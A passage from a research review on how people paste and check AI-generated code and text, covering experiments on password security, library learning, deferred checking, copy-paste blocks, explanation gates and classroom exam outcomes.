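Pasting can also improve security if the pasted code is better than what the programmer would have written. Evidence from before ChatGPT is mixed. Perry and colleagues cite a study that found code copied from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android apps, and vulnerabilities in 97.9% of those. But in an experiment on password storage with 40 participants, everyone who pasted code handed in a secure solution.

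Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password experiments after AI assistants had become popular. Twenty-one computer science students spent up to eight hours in a laboratory in 2023, adding a registration feature to a social network for a university. The researchers randomly assigned students to be told to use AI, to store passwords securely, both, or neither. They analysed screen recordings in ten-second intervals and scored the security of each solution from 0 to 7.

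The task was hard, and only eight students managed to store a password at all. Seven submitted code with some protection for passwords, and all seven had pasted it, five of them from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. The details show how little the act of pasting reveals about the result:

- The student with the top score of 7 read security guidance, learned about a strong hashing method called Argon2 and asked Copilot for code that used it.
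- A student who did not know what *salting* was pasted a ChatGPT answer that included it and scored 6, which the researchers regard as the industry standard. Salting adds random characters to each password before hashing, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.
- Another student changed some code from ChatGPT and lost half a point as a result.
- Two students received a good recommendation from ChatGPT but wanted code that needed no extra library. ChatGPT then gave them a weaker method. They scored 5 and 2.

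A student in the group told only to use AI received several suggestions in one answer. The student used the ones that made the program work and left out the one that would have protected the passwords, saying afterwards that security would have been a priority in a company. In a log, such selective copying could look like critical use, and it probably was, judged by whether the program worked.

In interviews, 11 of the 21 students stressed the importance of checking AI answers, but the recordings showed only two students who checked every snippet before using it. One scored 5, and the other never got the program to work and scored 0. The student who pasted a secure answer without understanding salting ended up with a safer program than either of them, though two people are too few to show that checking is useless.

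What people asked for seems to have mattered more. In a second experiment, in 2024, researchers randomly assigned instructions to 80 freelance developers. Telling them to store passwords securely significantly raised security scores, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken the effect. Developers who received both instructions also scored higher than those who used no AI, but that comparison is less reliable because some of those who used no AI had chosen to work without it.

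### Learning a new library

Someone who pastes AI-generated code may miss a chance to learn how to spot errors, even when the code is correct. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

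Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution to both tasks. Everyone could use web search and had up to 35 minutes. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI copied the instructions into an AI system and pasted the results back. The second pilot had stricter warnings, but about 25% still used AI. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they used screen recordings to confirm that people in this group did not use AI.

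In the main experiment, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not reliably faster, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI had more practice at this, as they typically met three errors during the tasks, while people with AI met one. Programmers also need debugging skills to catch a model's mistakes, so the result gives some reason to expect that people who used AI would accept more errors later. The experiment did not test that directly, because the quiz did not ask anyone to accept or reject new AI output.

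#### Pasting, retyping and asking for explanations

Within the AI group, nine people pasted the assistant's code, nine typed it out by hand, four did some of each and four mostly wrote their own. Those who pasted finished fastest. Those who retyped took about as long as people without AI, but their quiz scores did not differ notably from those of the people who pasted. With nine people in each of these two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from typing, but it provides no evidence that people understood retyped code better than pasted code.

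What people asked the assistant was more informative. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 people into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or verify code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
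| Copied generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The six people in the first and fourth rows got the assistant's code into their programs in almost the same way. Afterwards, the two in the fourth row asked the assistant to help them understand what they had copied. They scored 86% on average, compared with 39% for the four in the first row. A log that ended at the paste would not have distinguished the two groups.

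Copying and asking about concepts also overlapped. Seven people asked only conceptual questions, but just four in the whole AI group mostly wrote their own code, so at least three of the seven must have copied some code that came with the explanations.

People who repeatedly asked the assistant to check and repair their code scored lowest. They were clearly trying to get it right, and some sent as many as 15 queries. Like the consultants who argued with GPT-4 in the BCG experiment, they relied on the model both to produce answers and to check them.

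All of these comparisons within the AI group are observational, because the study randomized only access to the assistant and people chose whether to paste, retype or ask for explanations. Someone who already understood similar libraries might have asked better questions and scored well on the quiz anyway. The 86% comes from just two people, which is a reason to run an experiment that assigns people to ask follow-up questions but doesn't prove that such questions double a score.

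### Beginners who read the solution

Beginners know less, so they are less able to check code. In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 14 students in introductory programming courses to think aloud as they worked on three C++ tasks: finding the largest of several numbers, writing a timer that counted down from ten, and designing a game. The students could use any resource, including AI, as they would for homework. The researchers selected students who already used AI for some assignments, so the results do not show how common the behaviour is among beginners in general.

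Eleven of the 14 students asked for a complete solution at least once, often before they had written any code. Hak and colleagues counted pasting in the full task without further instruction as such a request, since a chatbot normally responds by solving it. Some students got a complete solution without wanting one. One wrote "do not give me the answer but teach me how to do it" and received the whole program. The same student later asked for ideas for games, received a finished game and used most of it.

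Eleven students also copied the AI's code directly. But many of them did read it:

| What students did with the AI's answer | Students | Average time among those who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Read generated code | 8 | 3.9 minutes |
| Made guided edits to their own code | 7 | 2.8 minutes |
| Copied code | 11 | 1.4 minutes |
| Adapted generated code | 7 | 0.8 minutes |

Hak and colleagues call this pattern "pseudo-apprenticeship". An apprentice watches an expert, then tries the work with help and gradually learns to do it alone. These students watched the AI produce a solution and studied how it worked, but they seldom changed it, tried another approach or asked a follow-up question.

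Many of these students already read the code before copying it, so a teacher's advice to do so would not have changed what they did. But they mostly read to understand the solution, and tended to assume that it was right. A student who reads code this way may learn some new commands and still overlook a missing requirement. The experiment did not measure how many errors students accepted, so it cannot show how often this happened.

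Not all students read the code they pasted. One student pasted code for the countdown timer and later admitted, "I do not know what thread::sleep_for means". That command makes the program wait, which was the main thing the task required students to learn. The timer could have worked correctly even though the student didn't understand the command.

Students did not reliably describe their own habits. Eight said that they critically evaluated AI code, and many said that they used AI only after trying other methods, but in the recordings most turned to it immediately after an error message. Before the tasks, 43% had said that they used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find a fault, but none of them opened one during the tasks.

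### Accepting first and checking afterwards

A participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment who was unsure about a detail of an encryption key said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". If people often work this way, the moment they accept AI output is too early to judge whether they check it.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found direct evidence that they do. This experiment came before *The RealHumanEval* and used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in grey text as a programmer types. Twenty-one people at a large organisation worked on a programming task for up to about 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen and labelled each short segment, choosing from 12 activities such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one.

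One of the 12 labels was "deferring thought", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to check it later. Participants used it 61 times, in sessions where they accepted about 350 suggestions in total.

Programmers had practical reasons to accept suggestions before checking them. Copilot showed suggestions in a single colour, and the editor added the usual colours that make code easier to read only after the programmer accepted them. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time. A line might call a function that did not exist yet, so the programmer could judge it only after accepting several more lines, when the function appeared. The suggestions programmers put off checking were not reliably longer than the others, so they were not simply putting off the long ones.

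Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking first, compared with 18% of those they had checked. This fits the low survival of accepted code in *The RealHumanEval*, and it seriously weakens the case for treating a high acceptance rate as a sign of carelessness.

Programmers who deferred checking may not always have checked later. In 54% of cases, the next activity they labelled after deferring was checking a suggestion. In the other cases, they may have checked later or forgotten. The label also describes an intention, and a person watching a recording of their own work may prefer "I planned to check it" to "I didn't think about it". As with the travel plans in Liu and colleagues' experiment, an edit does not prove that the person checked the output.

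Copilot's own log could not settle the matter. It recorded when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed the alternatives, but not what happened in between. To see checking after acceptance, a log would need to include at least:

- the exact text of each accepted suggestion and where it went in the program
- every later edit or deletion in that passage
- each time the programmer ran or tested the code, with the input and the result
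- any documentation or other source that the programmer opened

The log would also have to continue until the programmer finished the work, or it would miss later checks. Coding agents can write and run code themselves, so the log must show whether the person or the agent ran each test.

Even then, a programmer who reads a function closely and finds nothing to change would leave almost the same record as one who looks at the screen without reading. Mozannar and colleagues addressed this by asking people what they had been thinking, which took much of an hour-long session for each participant and is impractical for everyday work. Test inputs are easier to collect and may be more useful. For example, if a log for the function that guards "/safedir" recorded only "tests passed", it wouldn't show that nobody had tried a path containing "..".

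## Experiments that block, slow or display copying

When people choose whether to paste AI output, being rushed or inexperienced could explain both their pasting and their errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how easy it is to copy and measuring what else changes. If they make copying harder for a randomly chosen group, rushed and inexperienced people should be split roughly evenly between that group and the rest.

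### An accidental block

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) tested whether ChatGPT helps or harms people learning to program. They did not set out to study copying. In June 2024 they taught some Python to 107 students in a laboratory at a German university. Almost all were beginners or had never used the language. The students took a 20-question test, worked for 45 minutes through 24 short topics, each with an exercise, and then took a second test with similar questions. They earned a euro for each question solved in the second test. The researchers randomly gave some students ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in a window beside the exercises, but not during the tests.

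During the sessions, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting. Students who wanted ChatGPT to solve an exercise had to type in the question and then type the answer into the code editor. Some mistyped the question and got a wrong answer, and some miscopied the solution.

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that this extra work had kept students from using ChatGPT and so masked its effect on learning. They preregistered revised hypotheses and repeated the experiment three weeks later with 69 students and with copy and paste enabled. Judging from the paper's message counts, about 56 students had ChatGPT in the first experiment and about 38 in the second.

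Students with access to ChatGPT sent it 4.45 messages on average when they could not paste and 7.71 when they could. Almost all of the increase came from requests for solutions, which rose from about 1.9 to 5.0 per student. Requests for explanations stayed at about 1.4.

| Average number solved | First test (of 20) | Exercises (of 24) | Second test (of 20) | Improvement between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
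| Paste blocked, no ChatGPT | 3.1 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Paste blocked, ChatGPT | 3.6 | 16.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Paste enabled, no ChatGPT | 2.6 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Paste enabled, ChatGPT | 3.7 | 18.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

Students who had ChatGPT and could paste solved almost four more exercises than students without ChatGPT, a statistically significant difference. Neither they nor the ChatGPT users who could not paste improved significantly more between the tests than students without ChatGPT.

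### Replacing practice or adding to it

Lehmann and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two ways of using a chatbot. A student who writes "complete the function hypotenuse" has ChatGPT do the exercise, which replaces practice. Asking it to "explain what the str() function does" adds to practice, because the student still has to do the exercise. They expected the first student to get through more topics and the second to understand each topic better.

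To test this, they compared the ChatGPT users in the two experiments, adjusting for differences such as age, grades and first-test scores. Those who could paste solved 1.73 more exercises. But among students who had solved the same number of exercises, those who could paste solved 1.41 fewer questions in the second test. Each additional exercise went with 0.67 of a test question, so the two effects nearly cancel:

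0.67 × 1.73 − 1.41 = −0.25

The researchers conclude that students who could paste got through more material but understood it less well. This interpretation is reasonable, since students in the second experiment made 42% of their requests for solutions before trying the exercise.

However, the figure of 1.41 is less reliable than it looks. It compares students who solved the same number of exercises, and among them, those who paste tend to be less able than those who don't. If two students each solve 18 exercises, but one pastes in ten of the answers, the one who wrote all the code is probably the better programmer and would have done better in the test anyway. The overall difference of a quarter of a question avoids this problem, but it is too small to distinguish from zero.

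The evidence on explanations is also only correlational, because students chose what to ask. Among students at the same point in the exercises, each request for an explanation was associated with 0.25 more test questions solved, and each request for a solution with 0.31 fewer. Participants also chose what to ask in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where asking for explanations seemed to matter more than whether people pasted or retyped code.

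None of these scores measures whether students accepted wrong answers. GPT-3.5 could solve every exercise correctly when given the full question, so a student who pasted an answer without reading it was usually pasting a correct one.

#### How much an accident can prove

The researchers randomly assigned ChatGPT within each experiment, but not whether participants could paste. Everyone in the first experiment faced the block and nobody in the second did, so anything else that changed in those three weeks could have contributed to the difference.

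Lehmann and colleagues argue that the experiments are comparable because they used the same laboratory, procedure and pool of students, and because the students without ChatGPT in one experiment did not perform significantly differently from those in the other. But those two groups differed by 1.1 questions on the second test, more than the estimated effect of pasting. With so few students, that gap could be due to chance or to a real difference between the groups.

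A more cautious comparison uses ChatGPT's benefit within each experiment, which was 0.6 of a question with pasting blocked and 0.8 with pasting enabled. By this measure, the block made little difference to what students learned. The evidence that pasting increased ChatGPT use is stronger, because the change was large and has an obvious cause.

The block also stopped copying in both directions, so the extra requests for solutions could have come from the ease of pasting questions into ChatGPT, the ease of copying answers out, or both. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly blocking one direction at a time, with all the students in the same sessions.

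Even so, the accident gives better evidence about cause and effect than a log of voluntary pasting, because the students did not choose whether they could paste.

#### When ChatGPT itself was unavailable

Lehmann and colleagues used ChatGPT outages to study copying in a field study of 113 students on two programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They compared each homework answer with 50 solutions that ChatGPT had generated for the same question, and treated similarity to the closest match as a sign of copying. Students who were working during an outage submitted code that looked less like ChatGPT's.

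Using only the differences that outages produced, the researchers estimated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grade on every later question by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. An estimate that ignored the outages put the loss at 0.02. Both suggest that students learned less, but the larger estimate is hard to believe. The typical answer had a similarity of 0.42 to ChatGPT's, so by that estimate a student who submitted ten identical answers instead of ten typical ones would lose about 0.35 on each later question, in courses where the average grade was 0.95.

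### Rationing the chatbot

A teacher might limit how much a chatbot will write instead of preventing copying. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues tried this in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), a pilot study with 24 students at the University of Minnesota. Each student had about half an hour to write at least 300 words on whether colleges should encourage students to study what interests them rather than what leads to jobs. The researchers randomly assigned eight students to write without AI, eight to use a chatbot as much as they liked, and eight to send it no more than three prompts. The chatbot gave this last group general guidance rather than finished text, in replies of up to 100 words.

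| | No chatbot | Limited | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Average writing time (minutes) | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Average similarity to the chatbot's text (0 to 1) | – | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average grade | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |

The result on authorship is the most striking, but it depends on three people. If the limit had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about three times in ten. The six remaining students in the unlimited group were all unsure whether they would submit the essay as their own, while one student in the limited group said no. Unlimited access seems to have left students in doubt about authorship rather than convinced that the essay wasn't theirs.

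Christenson and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only very large differences in quality. The cause of any difference is also hard to identify, because the limited group had fewer prompts, shorter replies and a different kind of help. An essay will be less similar to a few sentences of advice than to a drafted paragraph, even if the student copies as much as possible in both cases. The students were also writing opinion essays, so the study did not test whether they would catch a false statement.

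### Requiring an explanation

Another approach lets people copy code only after they have explained it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this with 78 novice programmers, who had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, a third could insert code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one click, and a third had to pass an "explanation gate" before inserting code.

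When students in the last group tried to insert code, a window opened where they had to explain the code's logic and how it handled "state updates" (changes to the information the program tracks). A second AI model graded the explanation from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or higher unlocked the code, and students with a lower score got guiding questions and another attempt. On average, students faced this check between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts each time. Most rejected explanations just repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

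Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and put a fault into each program. A course appeared on the student's timetable but vanished when the page reloaded, because the program no longer waited for the database to confirm the change. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| | Building time (minutes) | Score for the application | Fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88.4 | 65.2% | 18 of 26 |
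| AI without the gate | 48.2 | 92.4% | 6 of 26 |
| AI with the gate | 64.6 | 89.1% | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about 16 minutes and made little difference to the quality of the application, but ten more people could repair the program afterwards. In a survey, 72% of those who used the gate called it annoying or an obstacle, although 64% of the people in that group who fixed the fault said it was the only reason they knew where to look.

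This last answer also points to a weakness in the test, because the gate repeatedly asked how the code handled state updates and the fault was in a state update. The experiment shows that explaining part of a program helps people repair that part, but not that they would have found an unrelated fault. Participants also knew that something was wrong, whereas someone who pastes faulty code in ordinary work usually gets no warning.

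It is also unclear whether explaining produced the benefit, because the interruption itself may have helped, as Sankaranarayanan acknowledges. A fourth group that had to wait equally long without explaining anything would have separated the two effects.

#### Other kinds of friction

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, gives less reason for optimism. It compared seven tasks that students had to complete before they could use AI-generated code. The tasks included retyping the code, putting its scrambled lines in order, finding errors that the AI had added on purpose, and answering questions about how the code worked. An eighth group could use the code straight away. The 82 students practised under these conditions and then solved similar problems without AI.

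None of the seven tasks produced a statistically significant improvement. The best average score, 58.3, came from "lead and reveal", in which students answered a question about each step before the software showed them the corresponding line of code. Students who could use the code immediately averaged 31.5. With only ten or eleven people in each group, even this difference could be due to chance.

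The drawbacks were easier to detect. Students who retyped the code took about 17 minutes, compared with 10 for those who could use it at once, and one called the retyping "extremely annoying". Students who had to find the added errors reported more frustration than those with no task, and several found the errors confusing rather than instructive.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues then improved two of the tasks and had 42 students try both, along with unrestricted access. Lead and reveal, the most promising task in the first study, now had the lowest average score, at 55.0, compared with 57.6 for unrestricted access and 64.3 for a task in which students predicted the values of variables. The differences were again not significant. Lead and reveal took almost twice as long as unrestricted access, and predicting values took more than two and a half times as long.

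These studies can't rule out a benefit as large as the one Sankaranarayanan found, but they suggest that making students work for the code helps only if the work exercises the skill they will need later.

### Delays, hints and warnings

A delay is simpler than an explanation, which needs a second AI model to grade it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a test. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some had to read for ten minutes before using it, and some had only the book. The researchers predicted that reading first would work best.

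Delaying access to the tutor did not raise scores above those of students who had it from the start. Compared with students who had only the book, those with immediate access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, a clear improvement, while those with delayed access scored 0.13 higher, which could be chance. The abstract describes immediate access as significantly better than delayed access, but the difference of 0.21 is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.066). Students who had waited sent a burst of long prompts as soon as the tutor became available, whereas the others began using it gradually as they read.

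The delay also cut students' tutoring time from 25 minutes to 15, so they may have done worse because they had less help. They were using the tutor to understand a text, not to produce an answer they could paste, and a short pause before each paste could have quite different effects from a ten-minute wait for a tutor.

#### Assistants that withhold answers

A chatbot that gives hints leaves students less to copy. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics. One group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another had a version that guided them with hints, and a third had no AI. Robinson (2026) reports in *They looked like they were learning. Then the AI was taken away* that in a later exam without AI, students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower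 than those who practised without AI.

Fischer and colleagues report that the version that gave hints did not have this harmful effect. But Lehmann and colleagues point out that it also made fewer errors, so withholding the answers may not fully explain the difference. Avoiding harm is also a more modest result than improving on ordinary practice.

Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, made it harder for students to write a prompt rather than to copy the output. In two sessions of a graduate robotics course, 26 students had to say whether they wanted to understand, write or debug code and then fill in a form about their question. Another 32 used ChatGPT freely. The form did not improve students' test scores or programming. Most students did not see its value, and the better prompting habits it was meant to teach did not last when the researchers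 removed it for a third session.

#### Prompts to look for errors

Most of these experiments measured learning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* comes closer to measuring whether an intervention makes people accept fewer errors. Its participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts with planted errors. Those who received a prompt about a plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those who received a "what if" prompt missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable but small, and no other pair of groups differed reliably. Designers therefore cannot assume that every reminder to think will reduce missed errors.

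Stronger interruptions may work better. In an experiment cited by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice. The designs reduced overreliance, but people liked them less than designs that let them overrely.

A warning can also be part of the answer. Welzel and Vincent describe earlier research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. Reading these words takes almost no time. Like Liu and colleagues' untested proposal to highlight names and numbers in pasted text, they draw attention to claims that need checking. The overlap bars in Welzel and Vincent's editor instead show how much text is borrowed, whether or not it is true.

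### What people do when they cannot paste

People who cannot paste AI output may check it more, but they may also just copy it in another way. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports an experiment in which paid online workers summarised a text. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of them used AI. Disabling copy and paste lowered the estimate only to 24.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers also asked workers directly not to use AI, it fell to 15.8%.

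Retyped text carries the same errors as pasted text, and sometimes new ones. Lehmann and colleagues saw students mistype both questions and solutions. Paste logs don't record retyping, so if an organisation blocks pasting, recorded copying could fall to zero while staff keep accepting the model's mistakes.

Others stop using the model, and the results depend on what they do instead. In the laboratory sessions where pasting was blocked, the six students who never used ChatGPT improved by 7.8 questions, more than the average for any group. They may have been keen learners who did not need it. Paid survey workers had less reason to make an effort. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% avoided the model's errors but gave poor, minimal answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about how to handle personal data.

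Some of the workers seem to have got around the block. The survey recorded no keystrokes for 13.7% of the workers, which suggests that they had disabled the monitoring script. One 72-word answer named Ada Lovelace as an ideal dinner guest and praised her "brilliant insights and poetic curiosity". Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of the group may still have used AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher share their rules had flagged when workers could paste, because those rules relied on pastes.

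Teachers and employers hope that these interventions will make people read more closely. One participant in Sankaranarayanan's experiment had planned to click and move on, but said of the gate, "It forced me to read the code I just asked the AI to write." But a required check may replace a voluntary one. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' first study, students who could use the AI's code immediately ran it 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for those who first had to predict its values and once for those who had to find errors added to it. The researchers suggest that these last two groups had already seen the code run during the task, which may have been enough of a check.

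Requiring a task before copying would not be enough if the task did not cover the fault. Sankaranarayanan's gate let students insert code once they could explain why it worked, and only the two highest grades required them to consider unusual cases or possible bugs. A student could correctly explain how Perry and colleagues' "/safedir" function checks a path, pass with a 3, and insert the code without noticing its security flaw.

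## Classroom records and later test results

Laboratory experiments usually last an hour or two, and participants have little at stake. Course records cover months of graded work, and many courses end with an exam that students take without AI. Researchers can therefore compare how students produced their coursework with how well they did on the exam. But students choose how much to copy, so any link between copying and exam results could again reflect differences between the students.

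### Learning loss and error acceptance

A student who pastes a correct answer into her homework without reading it has not accepted an error, but she may have learned nothing from the exercise, and an exam on the same topic will probably show this. *Learning loss* means that a student can do less afterwards than if she had done the work herself, while error acceptance concerns a mistake in a particular piece of work.

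| What the student does | Error in the homework? | Likely learning loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes a correct answer unread | No | Yes |
| Pastes a wrong answer unread | Yes | Yes |
| Solves the problem, then gives way to the chatbot's wrong answer | Yes | Less |
| Solves the problem, then uses the chatbot's answer to find a slip | No | No |

Students taking an exam without AI have no chance to accept or reject a model's mistakes, so a low score is evidence only of learning loss.

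Homework scores and exam results can move in opposite directions. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on research with more than 26,000 Chinese high school students. If their homework scores rose, their homework presumably contained fewer mistakes, so these students handed in better answers while learning less.

Accepted errors and learning loss both appeared in the experiment with Turkish high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), who ran the experiment, concluded in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and then scored lower on an exam without it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that this chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and that students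 copied its wrong answers onto their practice sheets. A chatbot that was always right would have prevented the accepted errors, but perhaps not the learning loss.

Learning less, as happened with debugging skills in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, could still lead people to accept errors in AI output later, but exam results are only indirect evidence of that.

### Three ways of asking, three ways of using the answer

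Jin and colleagues kept detailed records of what students copied and tested the students straight afterwards. The students answered ten multiple-choice questions about Vue.js, the web programming framework they had begun to learn a week earlier. They then had 20 minutes to build a to-do list application in six steps, with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, and answered the same ten questions again.

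The researchers gave each of the 427 segments from the 79 students' logs two ratings on three-level scales, one for the request for help and one for the use of the answer.

| Level | Asking for help | Using the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pastes in the instructions or requests the code | Pastes or retypes the code, or reads the answer and moves on |
| Active | Asks about a specific error or concept | Adapts the code or asks what part of it means |
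| Constructive | Asks for a hint or an example, or proposes an answer to confirm | Experiments with the code or writes a new version |

When a segment showed signs of more than one level, the raters chose the more engaged one. Even so, 44% of segments were passive on both measures. In only about a quarter of these (46 segments) did students paste in the instructions and copy out the answer. The rest could include segments in which students read an answer but never used it.

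#### The link with test scores

Jin and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how scores on the second test varied with each pattern, holding the other patterns and the first test score constant. The table gives the estimated difference in points, out of ten, for each additional segment of a pattern. Asterisks mark the two statistically significant results.

| | Passive use | Active use | Constructive use |
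|---|---|---|---|
| Passive asking | −0.017 | 0.202 | 0.371* |
| Active asking | −0.615* | −0.176 | −0.049 |
| Constructive asking | 0.397 | −0.243 | 0.153 |

Copying alone did not consistently predict poor results, since only one of the three numbers in the "passive use" column is clearly negative. The doubly passive pattern had no detectable association with scores (−0.017, 95% confidence interval −0.207 to 0.173). When students asked a specific question and then used the answer passively, each such segment was associated with a score 0.615 points lower (−0.980 to −0.251). When they pasted in the task but then experimented or wrote the code themselves, each segment was associated with a score 0.371 points higher (0.040 to 0.701).

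Surprisingly, copying the answer to a good question looks worse than copying the answer to a lazy one. Perhaps students asked specific questions because they were stuck. The doubly passive pattern may also mix harmful copying with harmless copying. Judging by the first test, students already knew the concept in 46% of the segments about the activity's central concepts, and students lose little by pasting code they could have written themselves. They were about as passive with concepts they knew as with those they did not, so counting passive segments does not separate harmful copying from harmless copying.

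The regression is too weak to show that copying is harmless. Students had two or three doubly passive segments each on average, so the interval allows for a difference of about half a point in either direction, which is large on a test where scores typically varied by about one point. The average score had risen from 6 to 9 out of 10, which left little room for anyone to score far above it, and 20 minutes gave differences in learning little time to develop.

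The model also had eleven predictors for fewer than 80 students. Among nine patterns, one or two could appear significant by chance. The coefficient of −0.615 remains significant after a standard correction for nine tests, but the coefficient of 0.371 does not. Another predictor, the total number of segments, appears to be the sum of the nine counts. If so, there is no unique way to divide the effect between the total and the counts. The total's coefficient was only 0.023, so this probably makes little difference.

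The heaviest copiers may be missing from the analysis, because Jin and colleagues excluded 11 logs in which students had pasted code from outside the website, presumably from another chatbot.

One result does suggest a habit. Doubly passive segments occurred back to back 102 times, more often than expected by chance, and students seldom moved from this pattern to a more engaged one. But the pattern was unrelated to their questionnaire answers about motivation and self-regulation, and nobody tested whether it would continue in another task.

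### Stronger associations over a whole term

*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer link in a C programming course at Purdue University. The course's server saved a copy of each student's program every time it was compiled. The researchers' software, also called Argus, searched these copies for signs of AI use, such as features of C that the course had not taught, dozens of new lines within a minute or two, and an assignment finished implausibly fast. It combined these signs into one score. The researchers averaged each student's scores over 13 assignments and compared the average with the student's marks in supervised written exams.

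| Spring term | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.161 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

In 2026, staff also manually reviewed the students with the highest scores and flagged 267 of the 584 who had taken the first exam. Flagged students averaged 61.9% across the exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Those with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

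This evidence covers far more students over a far longer period than Jin and colleagues' does, and the exams left more room for students' results to differ. However, the score is not a measure of pasting, because a student who retyped an AI-written program full of untaught features could score highly. The published correlations also do not show whether sudden insertions alone would predict exam marks.

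The correlation may also have arisen because students did badly in exams after letting AI do their homework, or because students who were already struggling gave their homework to AI. There was no negative correlation before ChatGPT, which gives some reason to think that the score does not simply pick out weak programmers. But few students had high scores in those years, so a real link would have been hard to see.

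#### An association older than ChatGPT

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to consider the second explanation. The study covers ten terms of a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University, in which one assignment had stayed essentially the same since 2020. Students could submit their code repeatedly, and the researchers counted how many lines changed between consecutive submissions.

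The average size of students' code changes nearly tripled between autumn 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and spring 2025, which is consistent with students pasting more AI-written code. Students who made larger changes also earned slightly lower marks on their individual projects, with a correlation of −0.16. But Zhang and colleagues found the same association in the years before ChatGPT. Less methodical students may tend to rewrite many lines at once.

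Project marks are also a poor measure of what students could do alone. The course banned AI for the individual projects, but students worked on them unsupervised, and half the students earned about 94% or more.

#### Comparing two kinds of problem

Another way to separate the two explanations is to compare topics that differ in how easily a chatbot can do them. FutureEd describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) that made this comparison for mathematics students. After ChatGPT's release, students got about 60% of word problems right in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer had fallen by roughly a quarter, which implies that students got about two thirds right before. Performance did not fall on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. Outside supervised tests, students answered more word problems correctly than before.

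A general decline in ability should have affected graphing too, so this is better evidence that AI use caused learning loss. But the researchers did not observe anyone using AI and could not say how much of that use involved copying.

### What students ask AI to do

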